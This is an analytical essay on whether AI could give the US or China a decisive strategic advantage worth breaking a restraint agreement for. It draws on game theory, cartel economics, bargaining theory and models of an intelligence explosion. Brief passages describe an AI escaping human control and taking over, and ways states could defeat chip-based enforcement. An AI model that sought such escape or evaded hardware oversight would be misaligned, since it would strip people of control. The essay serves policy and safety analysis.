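# Does AI offer a decisive strategic advantage worth breaking an agreement for?

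## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why would it tempt a state to break an agreement?

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to limit or slow the development of advanced AI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no binding agreement of this kind. Whether either would keep one is therefore hypothetical, but anyone deciding whether such a treaty is worth pursuing needs an answer.

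Two powers might agree to hold back on AI development, and some years later researchers in one or both might come close to a breakthrough, such as AI systems that can take over the work of AI researchers. Each government would then have to consider what it would gain by going first and what it would lose if the other side did. Going ahead, openly or in secret, would be a breach of the agreement, or what game theorists call defection. A government that cared enough about the treaty to sign it would probably keep it if the breakthrough would bring only better software and a few good years for exporters, but it is hard to see what clause would restrain a government that expected to gain lasting control over the other side.

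### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a term for that largest possible prize, "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put it more concretely: whoever controls the AI can use it to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

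Bostrom asked about a single AI project, which might be a company's or a government's. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) guide to the relevant chapter, splits his question in two: whether one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and whether it will then use the DSA to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. A state could hold a DSA and not use it, but its rivals would be unwise to count on that.

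A decisive strategic advantage is hard to get, and what it requires changes over time. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do it today. It adds that domination may require far more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every present and future attack. The early atomic bomb is a good test case because the United States alone had it from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities during those years. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost a huge part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Nobody can settle that argument now, but if a monopoly on nuclear weapons was not clearly a decisive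 strategic advantage, a monopoly on the best AI model is not clearly one either.

### The best model, a large edge, and an edge nobody can undo

People who talk about "winning the AI race" often don't distinguish between these, but a government considering breaking an agreement would need to know which one it could gain.

The actor with the best model has a lead, which is the time by which it reaches a given AI capability before another actor. According to The Cipher Brief's 2026 article *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, some assessments put China's open models three to six months behind the best American systems, and the research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months. The article concludes that such a lead is effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Grace points out that AI could outproduce the rest of humanity combined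 and still give nobody a DSA if the copies worked for many different owners, which is how most technologies have turned out.

The standard illustration of a large military or economic edge comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to popularise the idea of an AI race between states. His example, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, could have the same effect.

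The 1991 Gulf War is a vivid but limited example. The coalition destroyed an army in the field but left Saddam Hussein in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" than an opponent does not let a state impose its will. He cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though Iraq is debatable because the 2003 invasion did topple the regime, and the United States then failed to control what followed. His other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a tiny population with stone-age tools has driven off all outside contact. This example is weaker, as he partly admits, because no industrial country wants anything from the island badly enough to fight for it.

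Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Mateusz asks whether the United States could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm. Bostrom's definition has no condition about harm, so a ruthless state might meet it long before a scrupulous one met Mateusz's. Still, Mateusz is right that a state can have many degrees of advantage that fall short of a DSA. It might be sure of winning a war against all its rivals combined and still expect to suffer heavily. Or it might get its way in most negotiations and have to compromise in the rest.

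A DSA in the strict sense is an edge that no rival can undo, whether by outgrowing it, copying it, hiding from it or deterring its use. Advocates of racing are often vague about whether they mean this. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, but they needn't be. A country can have robust military superiority for decades, as the United States has over most of the world, without dominating everyone.

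### Why a decisive prize would be so tempting

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in a footnote why the difference matters for a state's incentives. A competition is a race only if it has a finish line. Countries compete over GDP, but they are not in a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the competition. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line. Without one, losing is much less frightening, because the winner cannot dominate the losers, at least if they act together, and the losers may catch up in time.

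So a DSA would make going first more attractive to a government and going second intolerable. Even a state with no wish to rule anybody might break an agreement because it feared the other side was about to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both hold back than if both race, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject that picture of AI, but they think it captures how advocates of racing see the situation.

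In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that any arms-control arrangement in the early period around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. In nuclear arms control, breakout means a dash from compliance to a usable weapon. He also argues, more persuasively, that governments will take the dangers of AI seriously enough to sign a treaty only once they believe AI will be extremely powerful. By then they will also believe that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good, which would give them a reason to break the treaty.

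A reader of Grace's post remarked in 2014 that a state leaving a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and find fissile material, while a state leaving a shared AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives. That looks half right today. A state training its own frontier model would need much more than thumb drives, since Aschenbrenner expects the largest training clusters to need about 100 gigawatts of power. But a state that stole a finished model could skip the training, and he thinks American laboratories guard their models badly enough to make this a real possibility.

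The temptation depends on what governments believe they would gain, and they could be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if states merely believe AGI will bring a DSA, they have a reason to wage preventive war to keep it from an adversary. The belief would have to be fairly specific, however. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a DSA from the claim that the United States could gain one in present conditions and soon enough to justify the effort. A government could accept the first claim for decades without being tempted to break a treaty.

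### Who expects a lead to last, and who expects it to fade

Four terms come up often in this dispute. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and views of its speed differ enormously. An intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems, which would make takeoff fast. Imitation is when a rival catches up, through its own research, published work, copying or theft. Adoption is when firms, government and armed forces start using AI. Writers often use "diffusion" for both imitation and adoption, but the two have different effects. Imitation shortens the leader's lead, while slow adoption doesn't shorten it but keeps the leader from getting much use out of it.

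The faster the takeoff, the more a given lead in time widens the capability gap, the difference in what two actors' AI systems can do at the same moment. If capability on some measure doubles every year, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the same lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64.

Bostrom's view rests on this effect. In Grace's summary, he observes that leading technological projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. In an accelerating takeoff, a project that started just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. Aschenbrenner similarly calls it plausible that "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, a condition people often omit when they quote him. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he refers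 to a lead of a couple of years.

By contrast, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds, so a breakthrough in methods need not bring rapid progress in the other two. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes in his summary of the essay, they propose splitting "intelligence" into capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is roughly how much it can change in the world. A state with a highly capable model might therefore gain little power from it.

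The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that great powers have gained on their rivals mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economies, and much less by inventing it first.

Some people who doubt the DSA don't think AI is a normal technology. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), contributed a dissent to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition in wartime. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This is a good argument against a small company taking over the world, but a much weaker one against a superpower doing so, because a superpower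 starts with a large share of the world's output and needs a far smaller multiple. A state that had just broken a treaty would also presumably guard its technology as if in wartime.

On the takeoff side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It denies both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress.

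*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) roughly sorts these views into three groups. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and either dies out or permanently loses its power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without letting any one state seize control of the rest. Aschenbrenner is a main source for the dominance doctrine. Bostrom appears mostly under extinction, since he also expects a fast takeoff but fears that the AI itself will win. Narayanan and Kapoor fit best under replacement, as does Ding, though the label suits Narayanan and Kapoor poorly because they expect people to keep working and to spend more and more of their time controlling AI. Some people appear under two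 doctrines. Amodei, for example, is cited under dominance for turning a temporary lead into a durable one, and under replacement for an AI boom that leaves the political order intact.

### What the prize requires

For a breach to win a DSA, five things have to be true.

1. The lead lasts. The rival must not catch up before the leader can use what it has. Aschenbrenner doubts that the United States would pass this test with its present security, since he expects China to be able to steal the key algorithms.
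2. The lead grows large. A few months in time have to become a wide gap in capability, and that probably takes an intelligence explosion.
3. The gap converts into power. On the usual account, AI automates most labour, automation brings economic and technological superiority, and that brings military superiority. Each step needs adoption, the slow part on Narayanan and Kapoor's view.
4. The power defeats the rival's countermeasures. A threatened state can sabotage, find allies or strike early. It may also have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even that.
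5. The holder survives taking the prize. It has to keep control of its own AI and avoid a ruinous war. It also has to avoid what Amadori and colleagues call a "snap coup", in which whoever controls the AI system seizes the state.

It is easy to overestimate how likely a chain like this is. Someone who gives each of the five links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about a 33% chance. Something that makes one link more likely can also make another less likely. A very fast takeoff makes the second link much more likely, but it makes the fifth less likely because the leader has less time to check that it can control what it is building.

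## How large must the prize be before breaking an agreement pays

A government considering a breach has to weigh what it might win against what it would lose when the agreement collapsed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the four possible outcomes when two states each choose to race to AGI or hold back. They start with the scores they think advocates of racing have in mind, then change one score at a time. They warn that only the order of the scores matters.

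| Assumption | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing are right | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings its own benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The advocates' scores produce a prisoner's dilemma. Racing scores 4 and holding back scores 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 2 and holding back scores 0 if the rival races. Making a race more dangerous lowers the 2 to 1, which is still more than 0, so the dilemma remains. On these scores, persuading two governments that a race would be bad for both doesn't give either of them a reason to hold back.

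Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a state has an incentive to race only if its rival does.

I think this slightly overstates the case for restraint. Racing scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should still race. It has a reason to hold back only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify by arguing that cooperation would reduce the risks of a race and might ease military tension. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. A government that took the numbers literally would hold back if it thought its rival was more than one-third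 likely to do the same.

A table like this covers a single choice. An agreement runs for years, a state that cheats has some time before anyone notices, and the other side can respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that response very important. They argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and they admit that their tables leave this out.

### The same choice over many years

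The following game is an illustration. Its payoffs are arbitrary and come from no published study, but it shows which quantities matter.

- R is what a state gets in each period while both sides keep the agreement.
- T is what it gets in each period of a breach that its rival hasn't yet answered. This lasts L periods.
- P is what it gets in each period once both sides are racing.
- q is the probability that the breach wins a decisive prize, and W is the total value of that prize.
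- d is how much a payoff next period counts compared with the same payoff now.

A government that trusts its rival to keep the agreement should keep it too if

R/(1−d) ≥ T(1−d^L)/(1−d) + d^L × [qW + (1−q)P/(1−d)]

The left side is the value of exercising restraint forever. The right side is the value of cheating for L periods and then taking a gamble that ends in either the decisive prize or an endless race.

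Suppose R is 3, T is 4 and P is 1, as in the table's "more dangerous" row. Let d be 0.95 and L be 2. If a period is three months, the rival needs six months to discover the breach and respond.

Restraint is then worth 3/0.05, or 60. A breach brings 4 in its first period and 3.8 in its second (4 discounted once). The race that follows is worth 20 when it starts, or 18.05 after discounting for two periods. The total is 25.85, so without a prize, a breach that goes unanswered for two periods is worth less than half as much as restraint.

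With a prize, whether a breach is worthwhile depends on q, the chance that it wins the prize. If the prize W is worth 80, q must be above 63%, and if W is 200, q must be above 21%. A prize of 80 equals what a state would get from collecting 4 in every period forever, as if it could cheat without the other side ever responding. A prize of 200 equals 10 in every period forever, more than three times what restraint brings.

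The same condition gives the smallest prize that would justify a breach at a given chance of success.

| Chance of winning the prize | Smallest prize that makes a breach pay | Compared with restraint (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 777 | 13 times |
| 10% | 398 | 6.6 times |
| 20% | 209 | 3.5 times |
| 40% | 115 | 1.9 times |
| 60% | 83 | 1.4 times |
| 100% | 58 | slightly less |

A state that is unlikely to win needs an enormous prize to justify breaking the agreement. A state that was certain to win would break it even for a prize worth slightly less than the agreement, because it also gains from cheating along the way.

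This is why the approach of a breakthrough could be dangerous. Early on, a breach might have a 5% chance of winning the prize, since the cheat would still need years of research and its rival would have years to catch up. Close to the breakthrough, the chance might be 40%. With a prize of 200, the value of a breach rises from 34 to 91, which is enough to make cheating worthwhile. With a prize of 80, it rises only from 29 to 48, and restraint remains the better choice throughout.

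If q is zero, there is no peak, but cheating can still pay if it goes unanswered for long enough. With these numbers, it must go unanswered for 22 periods, or five and a half years. So an agreement needs some way of catching cheats even when there is no decisive prize.

Impatient governments also have more reason to break an agreement. If d falls to 0.8 and the prize still brings the same amount per period, the thresholds drop from 63% to 48% for the smaller prize and from 21% to 16% for the larger one. A government that expects to lose office soon might discount the future about that heavily.

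### What cartels do in a boom

Economists have studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high although each could gain by undercutting the rest. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high.

In the simplest version of their model, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market for one period. If five firms were each earning 10, the cheat earns almost 50, a gain of almost 40. The others punish it by competing everyone's profits away from then on. If the cheat's lost future profits are worth 50, it won't cheat. Now suppose a boom raises each firm's profit to 15. Cheating gains almost 60, but the lost future profits are still worth 50, because in this model a boom today doesn't change what firms expect of demand tomorrow. Cheating now pays,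 so the cartel can't hold the monopoly price.

The cartel's best response is to lower its own price in the boom until undercutting no longer pays, which preserves a weaker agreement. Bagwell and Staiger (1990), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, apply the same reasoning to countries that have agreed on low tariffs. When trade surges, each country has more to gain by raising tariffs alone, so a temporary increase in protection by all of them keeps that gain too small to justify breaking the agreement.

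Softening an AI agreement would be riskier than lowering a cartel's price during a boom. As a breakthrough approached, the parties could allow each other more development, so that a cheat would gain less by exceeding the limit. But the extra development would also bring both of them closer to the breakthrough and might shorten the final dash to it, whereas a cartel's lower price doesn't make the boom any bigger.

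The historical evidence for the cartel theory is suggestive. Rotemberg and Saloner's longer working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), discusses a study by Bresnahan that found collusive pricing in the American car industry in 1954 and 1956 but competitive pricing in 1955. The economy grew 7% in 1955, and car production rose 45%.

They also look at the railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments of wheat in their figures for 1880 to 1886. But low prices may have caused the heavy traffic by drawing grain away from lake boats. How long ice closed the straits on the lake route is a better measure of demand for rail, because price wars can't affect it. The straits stayed closed for longer than usual in all three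 years, but they were closed just as long in 1883 as in 1884, and 1883 had no price war.

Cartel members can punish a cheater in later years, but nobody could ever punish a state that had won a DSA. In the repeated game, q is therefore also the chance that a cheater never faces the retaliation meant to deter cheating.

### A peak that both sides can see coming

Rotemberg and Saloner assume that a boom today doesn't change what firms expect of future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let those expectations change over the business cycle. In their model, the gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but collusion is hardest to sustain in a recession, because a firm that starts a price war then gives up less future profit. An agreement can therefore fail even if the gain from cheating hasn't grown, because its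 members expect less from keeping it.

This matters for AI because governments might see a breakthrough coming years ahead. In the repeated game, restraint is worth 60 only if both sides expect it to last. If each government comes to believe that the agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing into open racing in every period, the value of restraint falls to about 34. With a prize of 200, a 5% chance of winning is then just enough to justify a breach, when before it was far too low. A breach can therefore become worthwhile while the breakthrough is still far away, even if no government's chance of winning has risen.

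A known end date would be worse. If both sides were sure that the agreement would fail in a certain month, neither would have much to lose by cheating shortly before. Each would expect this of the other and want to cheat slightly earlier, and in theory this reasoning repeats until both want to cheat immediately. Real governments wouldn't know the date and probably wouldn't reason that many steps ahead, but a milder version is easy to imagine. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if an agreement had a fixed expiry date and AI developers were confident that nobody would renew it, they could spend the remaining time preparing to speed up.

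Fear that the rival will break the agreement first adds to the pressure to break it. Suppose a state gets nothing if it holds back while its rival breaks the agreement, as in the payoff table, or if it is dominated. At the peak, with a prize of 200 and a 40% chance of winning it, moving first is worth about 91 and moving second about 11. A government that would have been content with 60 therefore has a strong reason to avoid moving second.

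A foreseen peak can also give a state a reason to wait. A state that expects to be well ahead when the breakthrough comes would rather keep the agreement for now and breach it later, when its chances are best. Its rival, expecting to be behind by then, has a stronger reason to break the agreement early, perhaps by racing or by attacking the leading state's data centres while it still can.

### Why not make a better bargain?

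If racing leaves both states worse off, they should be able to find a deal that both prefer. The state about to pull ahead could promise its rival a share of the gains, or a say in how it uses the technology. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two reasons why states may go to war even when both would prefer a deal. They may have private information about their strength and resolve that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit credibly to the deal.

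Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, is at work in three situations where Fearon thought commitment could fail. In a preventive war, a state attacks because its rival is growing stronger. In a preemptive attack, a state attacks because whoever strikes first has an advantage. The third is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

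A state that is weak now but will soon be strong wants to buy off its rival. It can hand over whatever it has today and promise more later, but the rival knows that once the state is strong, it will want to keep the rest. The rival therefore believes the promise only up to a point. If the part it believes is worth less than what it could secure by fighting now, it fights. In general, Powell finds that bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure on its own.

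For preventive war the condition is simple. Suppose that war would destroy a fraction c of what is at stake, that the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by s, and that both states care a lot about the future. The declining state prefers to fight now if

s(1−c) > c

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

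AI resembles the Golan Heights because the capability that states would be bargaining over is also a source of power. Powell builds on Fearon's earlier result that if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight and one of them gives ground step by step. A sudden jump in the balance can make bargaining fail, but Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large when fighting destroys a fixed share of what is at stake. If war would destroy a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 points. Gradual AI progress would therefore give governments more chances to revise an agreement than an abrupt breakthrough would. But the revisions might heavily favour the leader, and after enough of them the agreement might no longer restrain the leader at all.

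Powell's theory is about war, and breaking a treaty destroys much less than fighting a war does. If a breach would destroy only 5% of what is at stake, his formula for preventive war would put the threshold at about 5 points. That threshold is too pessimistic, because victory in his model locks in the winner's gains, while an ordinary breach only starts a race. A breach comes close to victory in his model only if it can win something that the rival can't take back.

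The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to AI. It claims that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

Powell also drops the assumption that a state is a single actor. If winning a war would improve the ruling faction's chance of staying in power, it may choose to fight even when the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. For the same reason, a leader might break an agreement for a prize too small to make the breach worthwhile for the country.

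### How the form of an agreement changes the odds

Governments can't do much about the size of the prize, but they can design an agreement so that whoever breaches first is less likely to win it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements that would rely on a processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing, and in some versions it could block forbidden uses.

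They score a working agreement as 1 and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a score of 0. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning compared with keeping the agreement, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to breach wins. For example, if U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first state to breach has less than a 74% chance of winning.

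The result is very sensitive to U(W), the value of winning relative to the agreement, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56%. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. Nobody knows where the American or Chinese government would fall in this range, and a leader might not know either until they had to decide.

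One rule they derive from the inequality is wrong as printed. They write that the agreement is stable if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), however good the breaching state's chances are, but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds match only when winning is worth exactly twice as much as the agreement. If a state valued winning at 10 times the agreement, the printed rule would make a 10% risk of catastrophe enough to deter any breach, when the inequality requires 90%. The 74% figure doesn't depend on this rule.

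The choice of design matters because it affects P(W|D). In a verification-only agreement, the chips report their activity but don't block any of it. The other side can detect a breach quickly and respond at once, so Aarne and Petrie expect the first state's chance of winning to stay close to 50%. (The baseline is 50% because every race in their model that avoids catastrophe has a winner. If most races would end with nobody dominant, the chance would be much lower.) The drawback is that both sides still own large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement failed, they could immediately use all of them for forbidden work, and the race could be extremely fast.

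In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work. This makes a breach harder, but a state that bypassed the restrictions would gain more, because its rival's chips would still be restricted. If cheating meant physically tampering with chips one by one, the advantage would probably grow slowly, but a software flaw might unlock huge numbers of chips at once. This kind of agreement could therefore be less stable even though it is harder to break.

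Software updates create another opportunity to cheat. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which the major states must all approve each update, and chips lock themselves if no new update arrives in time. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from this lock could then shut down everyone else's by refusing to approve the next update. Letting a smaller group of states extend the old rules would prevent this, but members of that group could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping the old ones running in some of their own data centres.

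In the repeated game, slow detection makes a breach easier to justify. If a breach goes unanswered for eight periods instead of two, the chance of success needed to justify it falls from 63% to 50% for a prize of 80, and from 21% to 17% for a prize of 200. The real effect would probably be larger, because a state with a two-year head start would also be more likely to win.

The same reasoning applies to states deciding whether to sign an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's numerical example, a state with an 80% chance of winning an open race would refuse. It would sign if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the trailing state offered large enough concessions.

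An agreement can also allow states to leave openly. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre. Notice gives the other parties time to respond, but it does nothing about a secret breach. Finke expects that, without chips that can enforce the rules, reputation will be the main thing holding great powers to an agreement. Reputation matters most to a state that will still need to trade and bargain with the others afterwards, and a state that expects to win a decisive strategic advantage may think it won't need to.

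## How could a lead of a few months become decisive?

In most industries, a seven-month lead over a rival gives a firm only a temporary advantage. AI could be different because AI systems can do AI research. A state that automated this research first might make years of progress in the following months.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI systems expand the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Each improvement in software then lets the same chips do more research. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model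 almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### A worked example

Suppose two states are making AI progress at the same speed, and one is seven months ahead, which is about Epoch AI's estimate of the American lead over China. The leader automates its AI research, and its rival does the same seven months later. If automation doubles the leader's speed, the leader makes 14 months of progress, measured at the old rate, before the rival automates. If automation makes the leader ten times faster, it makes 70 months of progress. The capability gap therefore grows from seven months of old-rate progress to 14 or 70, even though the rival is still seven months behind.

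These gaps are easier to picture as differences in computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead can match its rival's model with about half the compute. A leader 14 months ahead needs a little over a quarter, and one 70 months ahead needs about one six-hundredth.

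William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a tenfold speed-up, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade", is likely if nobody agrees to slow down (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

If the rival later automates too, following the same path seven months behind and copying nothing, the gap at any moment is the progress the leader has made in the previous seven months. The gap therefore depends on whether the leader is still speeding up. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old rate if the leader's speed first jumps tenfold.

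| Time since the leader automated | Speed stays at tenfold | Speed doubles every 7 months | Speed halves every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 14 months | 70 | 140 | 35 |
| 21 months | 70 | 280 | 17.5 |

If the speed stays constant, the rival stops falling further behind but never catches up. If returns to research rise, the gap doubles every seven months even though both sides have automated. If returns diminish, the rival closes three-quarters of the gap within 14 months of automating, without stealing anything.

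According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine believe that after automation any gap can only grow, and at an ever-increasing rate. That is true if returns keep rising, but it doesn't follow from automation alone.

### How fast does the takeoff have to be?

Bostrom argues that a takeoff lasting only days or weeks would be over before a rival several months behind could begin its own. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), a blog post, describes such a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AI becomes superhuman and gains a decisive strategic advantage in a very short time. But in this scenario the AI itself has the advantage, and people can no longer control it. A government hoping to win this way would need reason to think that it, and not its AI, would end up in charge.

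A slower takeoff gives other states time to respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that a commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI for many uses, and that competitors might catch up with their own systems. They expect something closer to the existing balance of power to survive in the short term.

Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could be decisive also depends on a fast takeoff, in which a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Anthropic made a bolder prediction while raising money, which gave it an obvious reason to do so. It told investors, in a pitch that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

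Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought that even a gradual takeoff might give the leading project a decisive advantage. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expected AI to develop much as industry did in the Industrial Revolution. They thought that trade and theft would spread the technology, many projects would be only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions would form against the leader.

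Kokotajlo replied with a historical analogy, describing a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A one-year lead would then contain as much technological change as 10 to 100 years did the first time. An army ten years out of date in 1914 could still fight, but one a hundred years out of date would have faced machine guns with muskets.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he soon called one of his own key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. The analogy also weakens if spying and copying speed up along with everything else, because a one-year lead would then be much harder to keep.

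### Do the returns to research rise or fall?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed this question in a 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion, one that comes from better software without more or better chips. Their key parameter, r, is the return to research effort: the percentage by which software efficiency grows, over the long run, for each 1% growth in research effort.

The underlying equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of innovation. The philosopher Toby Ord sets it out in a paper on the mathematics of these feedback loops, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

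dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. β is larger when good ideas run out faster. In this notation, r is λ/β.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a 1% gain in efficiency is also a 1% gain in research labour. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

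Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half, making a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

That year and a half matters a great deal to a state with a seven-month lead. Suppose its rate of progress rose by the same proportion each month and reached ten times the old rate after 18 months. In the seven months before its rival automated, it would make only about 11 months of progress, compared with 70 in the earlier example. The gap would reach about 46 months by the end of the year and a half. So most of the leader's advantage would appear after the rival had also automated and could respond with powerful AI of its own.

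The estimates of r come from limited historical data, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty. Their paper isn't an independent check on Eth and Davidson's report, because both men also co-wrote the paper, along with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best-known sceptic of an intelligence explosion is the philosopher David Thorstad, author of *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Sceptics such as Thorstad object that arguments for an explosion often rely on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, list his paper as perhaps one of the two strongest against it. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson published a reply in 2025.

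Much historical evidence supports the sceptics. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Someone who expects an explosion can accept this and still argue that, unlike better wheat, better AI would add to the workforce that improves it. Progress would then slow only if ideas got harder to find faster than that workforce grew.

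That answer works only if labour is what limits research, and several other things might:

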